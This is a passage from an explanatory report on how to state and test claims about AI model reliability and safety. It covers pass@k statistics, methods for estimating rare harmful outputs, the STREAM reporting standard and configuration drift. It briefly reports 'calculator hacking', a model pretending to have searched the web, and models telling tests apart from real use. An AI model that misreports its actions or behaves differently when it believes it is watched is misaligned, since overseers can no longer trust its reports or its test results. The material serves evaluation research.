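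Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. *PythonSaga* (2024), a benchmark for programming models, credits the measure to Kulal and colleagues (2019). The measure suits programming because a programmer can run each attempt against tests and keep the one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, in *τ-bench* (2024), which tests customer service agents. Each customer gets only one attempt, so a company needs the agent to succeed every time.

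With n attempts at a task and c successes, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For 3 successes in 10, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts. Of these, 21 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92. None contains five successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is zero. These figures differ from 0.83 and 0.002 because the earlier calculation took 0.3 as the true rate, whereas 3 out of 10 is only an observation. Chen and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that putting an observed rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives answers that are too low on average. With ten attempts, either method is rough.

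An agent's success rate on a single attempt and its rate of succeeding on every one of several attempts are both averages over tasks, so calculating one from the other is risky. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) repeats a τ-bench result for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt and on 25% in all of eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The tasks must therefore have differed a good deal, with the agent nearly always completing some and rarely completing others.

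Newer agents can show the same gap. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash made three attempts at each of 48 tasks in one group. It succeeded at least once on 26 of them (54%) and all three times on 15 (31%). GPT-6 Astra's two scores were equal on another group of tasks, so it got each of those tasks right either on all three attempts or on none.

In May 2026, AISI tested a newer checkpoint that was also called Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. The older checkpoint and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3 of 10. These results don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better than the older one. The exact 95% intervals for their success rates are wide, at 26% to 88% for the newer checkpoint and 7% to 65% for the older one. Overlapping intervals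 don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the two results directly. If both checkpoints had the same success rate and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint.

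Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint really was stronger. It finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also describes an early version of Mythos Preview and a much stronger one from April. Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. Epoch AI thinks they were right about the early version, which means that they and their opponents were using the same name for two sets of weights.

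The same AISI publication contains a good example of a claim stated fully enough to test. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that would take a human expert 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in AISI's test set and the model runs in AISI's set-up with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

### A safety claim: what clean tests leave open

Suppose that before the office launches its folder agent, testers run it 300 times and it never deletes a file wrongly. If the probability of a wrong deletion is p per run and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a good approximation, in this case 1%.

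With 50,000 runs a day, a rate of 1% would mean 500 wrong deletions a day. The tests give no evidence that there will be that many, but they don't rule it out. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier example, the office should expect five a day, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Yet 300 test runs of the same agent would have a 97% chance of producing no wrong deletions.

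If each of N independent runs has probability p of producing an event, the probability of at least one event is 1 − (1 − p)^N. People sometimes confuse this with Np, the expected number of events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and gives the probability of at least one harmful answer as approximately 1. The average number of harmful answers per day is 1, but the probability of at least one is about 63%. The average is higher because some days have more than one.

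The two readings of "safe" require very different amounts of testing. To say with 95% confidence that the agent has at most a 5% chance of making even one wrong deletion in a day, the testers must show that p is below about one in a million. That takes about 2.9 million clean runs, or 58 days of the office's traffic. To show that expected losses stay below £500 a day, at £20 a file, they must show that p is below 1 in 2,000, which takes only 6,000 clean runs. Even the 2.9 million runs would support a claim about only one day of use, and no amount of testing would support the claim that the agent will never delete a file wrongly.

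Very large tests are possible when answers are short and a program can check them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on up to a million variations of simple mathematics problems. Where a model made no mistakes, the paper gives an interval of 0 to 0.00053% for its failure rate, which matches a 99% interval. The 95% upper bound used here would be 0.0003%. Even at that bound, a model run 50,000 times a day could fail about once a week, and few safety tests are as quick to run or as easy to mark as an arithmetic problem.

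These figures hold only if the test runs are independent and resemble the runs in use. If the 300 runs came from 30 prompts run ten times each, and each prompt always gave the same result, the testers would have only 30 separate observations, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to nearly 10%. "Measuring how instances of one model differ" explains how to correct for such grouping, and "Making claims about instances that communicate" covers instances that influence one another in use. A mismatch between tests and use is harder to correct afterwards. If no tester gave the agent a folder with duplicate file names, 300 clean runs are no evidence of how it handles one.

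### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see in tests

Developers can't run millions of careful tests before every launch, so several groups have looked for ways to estimate rare behaviour from fewer tests. Their methods use the fact that a prompt the model refuses in a single test may still have a small, measurable probability of getting a harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any trick to get around the models' training. When they took one answer per request, choosing the most likely token at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Models with the same single-answer rate can also differ over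 many samples. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a direction to its internal activity, much as researchers use persona vectors to strengthen a trait. They sample answers from the unsafe version, then weight each one by how likely the original model is to write it relative to the unsafe version. For example, if half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 1/5,000 as likely to write each of those, the estimated rate of harmful answers for the original is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. They can estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples, and their estimates match those from brute-force sampling, which needs 10 to 20 times as many samples.

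The method needs access to the weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that do not reason before they answer. It also depends on another model to judge which answers are harmful. A rate for one question may not hold when the question is reworded. The probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% when the request was reworded with the same meaning.

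*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's behaviour on a small set of queries to forecast its behaviour on a much larger one. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces the behaviour being studied. Most of the danger in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, which become more extreme as the number of queries grows. A developer with 1,000 test queries can estimate the elicitation probability exceeded by one query in 100 or one in 1,000, but needs a forecast for one in 100,000.

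The forecast relies on a regularity from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. In the simplest case, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same fraction. Suppose that the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk to five sixths of what it was. If the pattern holds, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 15,000 (an exponent of about −4.17), and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 3,000 (−3.47). Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest values in the test set and extrapolate from there. They calculate the chance of at least one event over the whole deployment as 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), which subtracts from 1 the product of each query's chance of passing without incident. When all the pᵢ are equal,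 this reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^N.

They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they encourage a developer to launch.

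Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This is plausible when a developer draws its test set from recent traffic, but much less plausible when attackers change their approach after each refusal. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little computation but misses outputs that give the same instructions in other words. They checked the forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas a popular service may receive a billion queries a day.

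Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI start from real use instead. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Another model grades the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of responses showing each kind is the forecast, which the researchers check after launch by applying the same grading to real traffic.

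Across 60 comparisons for three GPT-5-series models, most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, largely because many rates hardly changed. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

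The method's simulated conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests than handwritten tests are. This matters for every reading of "safe", because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether its own transcripts came from tests, it identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. It judged simulated conversations to be tests about as often as real ones.

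Simulation is less likely to reveal a danger the rarer it is. The researchers set their detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%. At 50,000 runs a day, misbehaviour at that rate would still occur about three times every two days. They also point out that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

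*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rarer events without needing the weights. The method generates prompts from a fixed mathematical distribution, keeps the tenth (say) that produce the worst behaviour, generates variations on those, and repeats. If three rounds each keep 10%, and 30% of the final set exceed the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. The paper uses this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output, with as few as 200 queries per model.

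But the probability depends on the distribution of prompts as well as on the model, and results varied widely when Eshra and colleagues changed the distribution. They advise readers to use the figures to compare models under the same conditions, not to estimate how often users will see the behaviour. The office with the folder agent would get a better estimate of everyday errors from a simulation based on its own past requests. For errors too rare to appear in that simulation, the office would have to combine real requests with one of the methods for rare events, and the estimate might be off by a factor of ten or more.

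### Whether a claim about weights should cover every configuration

Claims about a single configuration may be too narrow for someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights. After publication, anyone can remove the safeguards, build a better scaffold or train the model further. A low rate of harm in one configuration then offers little reassurance, and it seems a claim about the weights should cover every configuration in which they could run.

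Several results support this objection. AISI says its limit of 2.5 million tokens and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. On the simulated networks, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Angell and colleagues turned models that nearly always refused into ones that often complied by adding a direction to their internal activity, without further training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt or a similar adjustment can bring out, from capabilities that are absent until someone trains the model to have them. If a tester tries ten prompts and none brings out a capability, it may be either latent or absent.

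The reply is that no test could support so broad a claim. The possible prompts and scaffolds are endless, and someone may later invent a better one. The upper bound on an event's rate after zero observed events doesn't help either, because it applies only to samples from a known distribution, and nobody can draw a random sample from all possible configurations. Zhao makes the related point that evaluators can assess reliability only for specified users and conditions of use.

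The reply has less force against positive claims. Showing that these weights can finish *The Last Ones* takes only one successful configuration, which AISI found, whereas showing that they cannot finish *Cooling Tower* would require every configuration to fail. The older Mythos Preview checkpoint failed *Cooling Tower* in April. That test covers attacks on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment, but the checkpoint got stuck in the office network that leads to them. AISI therefore declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

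When the decision is whether to publish weights, testers can make a broader claim that still has limits. They can fine-tune the model to comply, give it their best scaffold and a large budget, and report that a skilled team failed to get X from it after three months. Whether a stronger team would also fail remains open to argument, and that argument should draw on how far short the model fell and how quickly its results improved with effort. Zhao treats security separately from reliability for a similar reason, since a security claim needs an analysis of the threats. The publisher has to say which attackers it is considering and how much money, skill and time they are likely to have.

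## Naming the tested object in an evaluation report

When AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, one name covered two sets of weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, are the same model with different safeguards, so if only Fable 5.1 refuses a request, the refusal is not evidence of a limit in the weights.

A name that specifies both the weights and the safeguards can still leave a score unexplained. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and on the same day 99.9% on a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing context. Someone comparing Astra with a rival needs the 62.7%, while a customer who will run Astra with OpenAI's features may care more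 about the 99.9%. A reader who sees only "GPT-6 Astra: 99.9%" can't tell how much of the score is due to the weights.

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a model report, model card or system card that they publish with a new model. This document is often the only public record of what they tested. To let readers identify the tested object, it has to specify the weights or snapshot, their relation to the released version, the system prompt, the scaffold and tools, the sampling settings, the token or time budget, the state of the safeguards, the number of runs and the dates.

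### The STREAM standard and its "model instance"

The most detailed public checklist for evaluation reports is *STREAM (ChemBio)*. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups and covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A grader gives each criterion one point, half a point or none. Only what appears in the model report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for details published only in a separate paper about the benchmark.

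STREAM grades only the reporting of a test, so a developer could earn full marks for an honest account of a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe.

STREAM uses "model instance" for a tested version, not a running copy. A near-final checkpoint with its safeguards off is one model instance, even if the testers hold 5,000 conversations with it, which this report would count as 5,000 instances. STREAM's model instance is closer to a configuration, except that the prompt and scaffold come under a separate criterion. The term "tested version" avoids the confusion.

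### The version and its distance from the released one

Criterion 3(i) has four parts. A developer needs the first two for half a point and all that apply for a full point.

Part A asks the developer to say which tested versions were identical to the one it deployed, or to say that none was. Otherwise, readers will tend to assume that the scores are for the deployed version. McCaslin and colleagues note that earlier snapshots are often less capable, so a reassuring score from an early checkpoint may understate what customers can do with the final model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight companies, includes this kind of statement for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reporting that Anthropic ran its final rounds of safety evaluations on the version it released. Readers would still need to know which of the published scores came from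 those rounds.

Part B applies when a developer tested anything other than the deployed version. The developer then has to say which versions had the full set of safeguards planned for release and which had a reduced or minimal set.

Part C applies when the developer did not test the deployed version. It asks for an estimate of how much the tested and deployed versions differ in capability. No established method exists for this, so McCaslin and colleagues accept several. A developer can run both versions on a benchmark that is not too easy for them, explain how their training differed and what effect that probably had, or give a brief judgment in words. The last option is weak because readers cannot check a statement like "we expect similar capabilities."

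A benchmark comparison is better, especially when both versions answer the same questions. Suppose the checkpoint gets 120 of 200 questions right and the released model gets 128, a difference of 4 percentage points. From these totals alone, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5.5 to 13.5 points. If the developer also reports that the released model alone was right on 16 questions and the checkpoint alone on 8, the interval narrows to between −0.8 and 8.8 points, because the questions on which they agreed no longer add noise. The released model may still be no better, but a gap of more than about 9 points is now unlikely, so an evaluator can use tests of the checkpoint to say something useful about the product.

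Under Part D, a report should use the same label for each model version throughout. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model, Apex 2.7. "Apex 2.7-pre" is a near-final version without mitigations, and "Apex 2.7-post" is the final version with them, identical to the one the company released. When every score has such a label next to it, readers can tell which version was tested.

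Each Apex label also has a date, but the example mixes two formats, as in 15/12/2024 and 1/20/2025. The date on Apex 2.7-pre, 1/11/2024, could therefore mean 1 November or 11 January. This makes the checkpoint either six weeks or eleven months older than the final version, a difference that matters a lot for Part C. Writing the month as a word would remove the ambiguity.

A developer should also list the versions whose scores it decided not to publish. McCaslin and colleagues mention that companies have sometimes tried several variants of a model on one benchmark, which lets them pick the variant that suits the benchmark. Suppose ten variants all have a true success rate of 50%, and the developer tests each on 100 separate questions. The best of the ten will score about 58% on average, purely by luck. When the test measures a dangerous capability, the developer may instead be tempted to report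 the lowest score, which would average about 42%.

### Safeguards on, off and bypassed

A low score on a test of weapons knowledge may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refuses to answer. Criterion 3(ii) is meant to let readers tell these apart. For half a point, the developer must list the relevant safeguards and say whether the testers tried to get around them. If the developer tested a version without safeguards, it can meet the second requirement by labelling that version and showing its scores beside those of the safeguarded one. For a full point, the developer must also say which safeguards each tested version had, how hard the testers tried to bypass them (or why they did not try), and, where relevant, how much refusals affected the score.

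"Safeguards off" can mean two things. STREAM's examples of safeguards include safety fine-tuning, unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge) and content classifiers. Switching off a classifier leaves the weights unchanged, but a version without fine-tuning or unlearning has different weights. A report should list the two kinds of safeguard separately, because the results come from the weights that customers use only when the classifier alone is off.

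A version without safety training may not show the most that a model can do. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with mitigations than without them on two chemical and biological tests. They suggest that the training used to stop a model refusing may damage its performance. A developer could therefore underestimate the danger by testing only the unrestricted version or only the safeguarded one, so testing both is safer.

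Refusals can badly distort a comparison. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses models for biological risks, tested a version it labels "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2" at xhigh reasoning effort. On two of its benchmarks, the checkpoint beat the refusal-corrected scores of every other model except Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, which refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions.

An evaluator can correct for refusals by counting only the questions the model answered. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 32 of the other 40 right, its raw score is 32% and its corrected score is 80%. The correction assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. If those were the hardest, 80% is too high. The test alone establishes only that the model would have scored between 32% and 92% without refusals, so the evaluator should publish the number of refusals along with the corrected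 score.

### Prompt, scaffold, sampling and budget

Criterion 3(iii) covers elicitation, the steps testers take to bring out a model's full ability. For half a point, a developer must describe how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and whether they used tools, a scaffold or extra fine-tuning. For a full point, the developer must also report the prompt design process, example prompts where applicable, a list of the tools, a description of the scaffold, limits on tokens or time, settings such as temperature, and the data or methods behind any fine-tuning.

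STREAM has no separate item for the system prompt, but it should. If the testers used no system prompt and the product has a long one, readers can't tell whether a behaviour seen in the test would also occur in the product. A report on a test of character or preferences should also record the persona.

Scaffolds and tools matter most for agents. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government testing bodies, does not cover tests of agents. Many of its practices still apply to them, but agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and the configuration of the sandbox (the closed-off computer in which the agent works). McCaslin and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues (2023), who found that tool training, scaffolding or step-by-step reasoning could each raise a model's benchmark scores to the level of a significantly larger model. If a report omits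 the scaffold, a reader may credit the model with gains that came from the scaffold. STREAM lets a developer just name an open-source scaffold, but the report should also give the version number, since scaffolds change too.

The sampling method determines what kind of claim a score can support. In one of STREAM's model answers, the testers generate five responses to each question and keep the one with the highest score. This requires the grading key, which an ordinary user doesn't have. Like a pass@5 score, the result is evidence of what the model can do, but it exaggerates what the model tends to do.

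Another of the invented examples gives three scores for one model. It averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with additional scaffolding. With the additional scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five responses, it reaches 63.7%. The example shows how much scores can vary for one set of weights, but the last step changes both the budget and the sampling method, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed. A fourth score, with the same scaffolding and larger budget but ordinary averaging, would have separated the two effects.

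The token and time limits in a test often differ from those customers get. STREAM's example of good reporting has a limit of 16,384 tokens per response, double the limit in deployment, and a time limit of 120 seconds instead of 30. Higher limits suit a test of dangerous capability, since an attacker may find a way around the deployment limits. Results obtained with them would be misleading in a claim about everyday performance. If a report omits the limits, readers also can't tell whether higher ones might have changed the result, as they might have for Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated networks.

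### Runs and dates

Under criterion 4(ii), a developer should give a measure of uncertainty and the number of evaluation runs. An "evaluation run" there is one pass through the whole benchmark, but a run as defined earlier is one instance working through one task. Ten passes through a test of 48 questions are ten evaluation runs, or 480 runs in the earlier sense. If a developer reports only "ten runs", the phrase could mean either, and the amount of evidence differs by a factor of 48.

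Apex 2.7-post has a mean score of 47.3% over ten passes, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The standard deviation in a related example is 8.2 points. Twice that, divided by the square root of ten, is 5.2 points, which is the distance from the mean to either end of the interval. The interval therefore seems to reflect only how much the score varied between passes. It does not cover the uncertainty from using one particular set of questions, which more passes would not reduce. An evaluator should state which uncertainty an interval covers, because a claim about new questions must account for both.

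The record should include at least three dates: when the developer fixed the weights, when the testers ran the test and when the version went on sale. STREAM's labels can include the first and last, but STREAM has no separate item for the test date. That date matters if the testers reached the model through an alias, which may since have moved to another snapshot, or if the agent searched the web, where the answers may have appeared in the meantime. The section "Checking that running copies match what was tested" covers changes after release.

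### How three real reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of STREAM's authors used the standard to grade the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). Version 1 was the latest version of the standard at the time.

Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, including eight in full, but no single report came close to that total for any test. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part for a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. For their best-documented tests, the Claude report met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation, so readers could not have reconstructed the tested configurations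 from them.

One of their cases shows that a report needs to name the test as exactly as the model. All three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a form with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio later gave both models the harder form, which requires picking out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier form may have been unable to separate the two models, so a reader of OpenAI's report could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1 in virology.

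These grades come from a small and somewhat unfair sample. The three companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Two analysts graded most of the tests independently, all three authors settled disagreements together, and the companies had a chance to object. But the graders had helped write the standard, and they accept that others might grade some items differently. Reporting seems to them to have improved over time.

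### Models, systems and modifications in official texts

A developer that changes a model also has to decide whether the law still treats it as the same model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, distinguishes models from systems. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. According to the Act's preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

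The Act's "model" is close to the weights, its "system" is close to the deployed system, and a configuration falls between the two. Two configurations with the same weights but different system prompts contain the same model in the Act's sense, even if one refuses a request that the other answers.

In the Act, a "substantial modification" is a change to a system after it goes on the market that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter its intended purpose. So a company can substantially modify a system without changing the weights, for example by turning a tool for summarising letters into one for ranking job applicants.

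Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a model's life begins with the large training run that first produces it and includes whatever the provider does to it afterward. As a rough guide, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁴.

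This rule settles who has legal duties, but it is a poor guide to whether old test results still apply. The narrow fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment takes only a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model, so under the guidelines the result would not be a new model. An evaluator would still need to test it again. Likewise, AISI's two Mythos Preview checkpoints would count as one model if they came from the same large training run.

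The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, also from July 2025, is closer to what an evaluator needs. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update their model reports when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Its examples include material changes in capability from further training, new tools or more computing power per answer, the last two of which leave the weights unchanged. The EU can amend all of these texts, so a report that relies on one of the definitions should give the date of the version used.

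American guidance is voluntary and still in draft. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on benchmark tests of language models and agent systems. The draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responded with findings on agent reliability from 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a separate draft on whole systems and their effects in use. An evaluator who cites "NIST guidance" should therefore name the document, because the first draft includes tests of a model by itself, while the second is for assessing a system in its setting.

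### What disclosure costs, and what attestation can replace

Developers have two good reasons to withhold some of this information. A detailed account of how testers got past the safeguards could help an attacker do the same, and a good scaffold may be worth money to competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest both concerns may help explain why no report gave full details of elicitation.

Most of the fields that identify the tested object carry little risk of either kind. A competitor gains almost nothing from a version label, a test date, the number of passes or a statement that the classifier was off. The sensitive material is mainly the exact prompts, the scaffold's code, the fine-tuning data and the methods for bypassing safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar distinction for biological tests in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025). The public tier covers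 which models were tested, a tier for trusted networks covers general information about enhancements to the model, and a private tier covers specific vulnerabilities.

But the Frontier Model Forum adds that the tier of some items, including the models tested, may depend on the results. A company could therefore withhold a model's name when the results are alarming, which is when outsiders have the most reason to want it. It may be right to withhold the details of an alarming result for a time, but a customer already using the model has a strong claim to know that the result concerns that model.

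STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive detail out of its report without losing marks, through attestation. The developer gives the omitted detail to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and says in the report that it has done so. The developer also includes a statement from the third party about that detail.

This works well for plain facts. An outside body can confirm that the tested weights were the released weights, or that a secret system prompt was the same in the test and the product, and readers lose little by not seeing the evidence. It works less well for the quality of elicitation. If an institute confirms that the testers followed best practice, readers still can't judge whether a better scaffold would have improved the model's results, and other researchers can't repeat the test. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed report may not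 let others reproduce its results, because the model version, the scaffold or the test itself may be private.

Readers also have to trust the third party. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. An AI developer that chose its own attester and controlled what the attester saw could mislead people in a similar way. Some outside evaluators have taken steps to protect their independence. SecureBio follows published principles that build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and it has released reports on unreleased models independently of their developers. An attestation is most useful when it names the version, lists the withheld items that the attester saw, gives the date and discloses who paid, all of which are missing from a statement like "An external partner reviewed our methodology."

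### A specimen entry

The entry below is for an invented model, Harrow 3, which works as a folder-tidying agent like the one in the earlier example. The office wants to know how often Harrow 3 deletes a file it should have kept.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | Harrow 3, snapshot of 4 May 2026 |
| Relation to release | Identical to the weights released on 18 May 2026 |
| Labels | H3-filter (deletion filter on); H3-open (deletion filter off); same weights in both |
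| System prompt and persona | The released folder-agent prompt, version 2.1, printed in full in an annex; default assistant persona |
| Scaffold and tools | TidyDesk 1.8; the agent can list, move, rename and delete files; no web access |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0; medium reasoning effort; one attempt per folder, with no selection among attempts |
| Budget | 200,000 tokens or 20 minutes per run, whichever comes first |
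| Safeguards | Safety training in both versions; deletion filter as labelled; no attempts to bypass it, because the test concerns accidents and not attacks |
| Test items | 3,000 different folders, drawn at random from the office's requests in April 2026 |
| Runs | 3,000 with each version, one per folder; no refusals |
| Dates of test | 6 to 9 May 2026 |
| Event and judge | Deletion of a file on the office's list of files to keep; two members of staff checked every deletion |
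| Result, H3-filter | 0 wrong deletions; 95% upper bound 0.1% of runs |
| Result, H3-open | 5 wrong deletions (0.17% of runs); 95% interval 0.05% to 0.39% |
| Withheld | The filter's rules; an outside auditor, paid by the developer, saw them and confirmed on 20 May 2026 that the released filter is the one tested |

The result for H3-open shows that the weights can delete files wrongly, so the report can't claim that Harrow 3 never does. Nor can it say that the agent is safe for every office, since all the folders came from one. The entry does support this sentence about the released configuration:

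"When the version of Harrow 3 released on 18 May 2026 runs with its deletion filter on in TidyDesk 1.8, under the settings and limits above, it wrongly deletes a file in at most 0.1% of runs (95% confidence) on folders like those this office submitted in April 2026."

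## Checking that running copies match what was tested

The entry for Harrow 3 describes the agent as testers found it in May 2026. An office that still relies on it in October needs to know whether the copies handling its folders behave like the tested ones. Sharing a name doesn't guarantee this, because copies with the same name may have different weights, and copies with the same weights may run on different chips with different software. Harrow's entry has no field for numerical precision or hardware. These differences arise outside the conversation, whereas "Measuring how instances of one model differ" covers those that arise within it, from context and random sampling.

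### Why copies with one name can behave differently

The provider may have pointed the model's name at different weights. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts open models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model about twice the size. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports a change, detected from outside the company, that matches this entry in Together AI's changelog. Because the old name included a version number, a customer could easily have taken it for a fixed snapshot.

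A router can make a similar switch for only part of the traffic. It may choose between models by design, or send requests to the wrong servers by mistake. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) adds that a provider might use a lighter model at busy times or pick a variant to suit the question. If a tenth of requests go to a second model, a tester who sends ten requests has a 35% chance of never reaching it.

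Providers can also store the weights less precisely, which is called quantization. Storing LLaMA-2-13B at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 would shrink it from 26 gigabytes to about 6.5, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the served model would be an approximation of the published one.

Copies with identical weights may do the arithmetic differently on different chips. A compiler translates the model's operations into instructions for a particular chip, and those instructions may run some steps at a different precision. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own optimizations.

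The number of requests in a batch can also change an answer, because it can change the order in which numbers are added. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order can affect the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and the score of candidate token A is the sum of 12.3 and four terms of 0.04. If the machine adds the small terms to 12.3 one at a time, rounding removes each of them and the score stays at 12.3. If it adds the small terms together first, the score rounds to 12.5.

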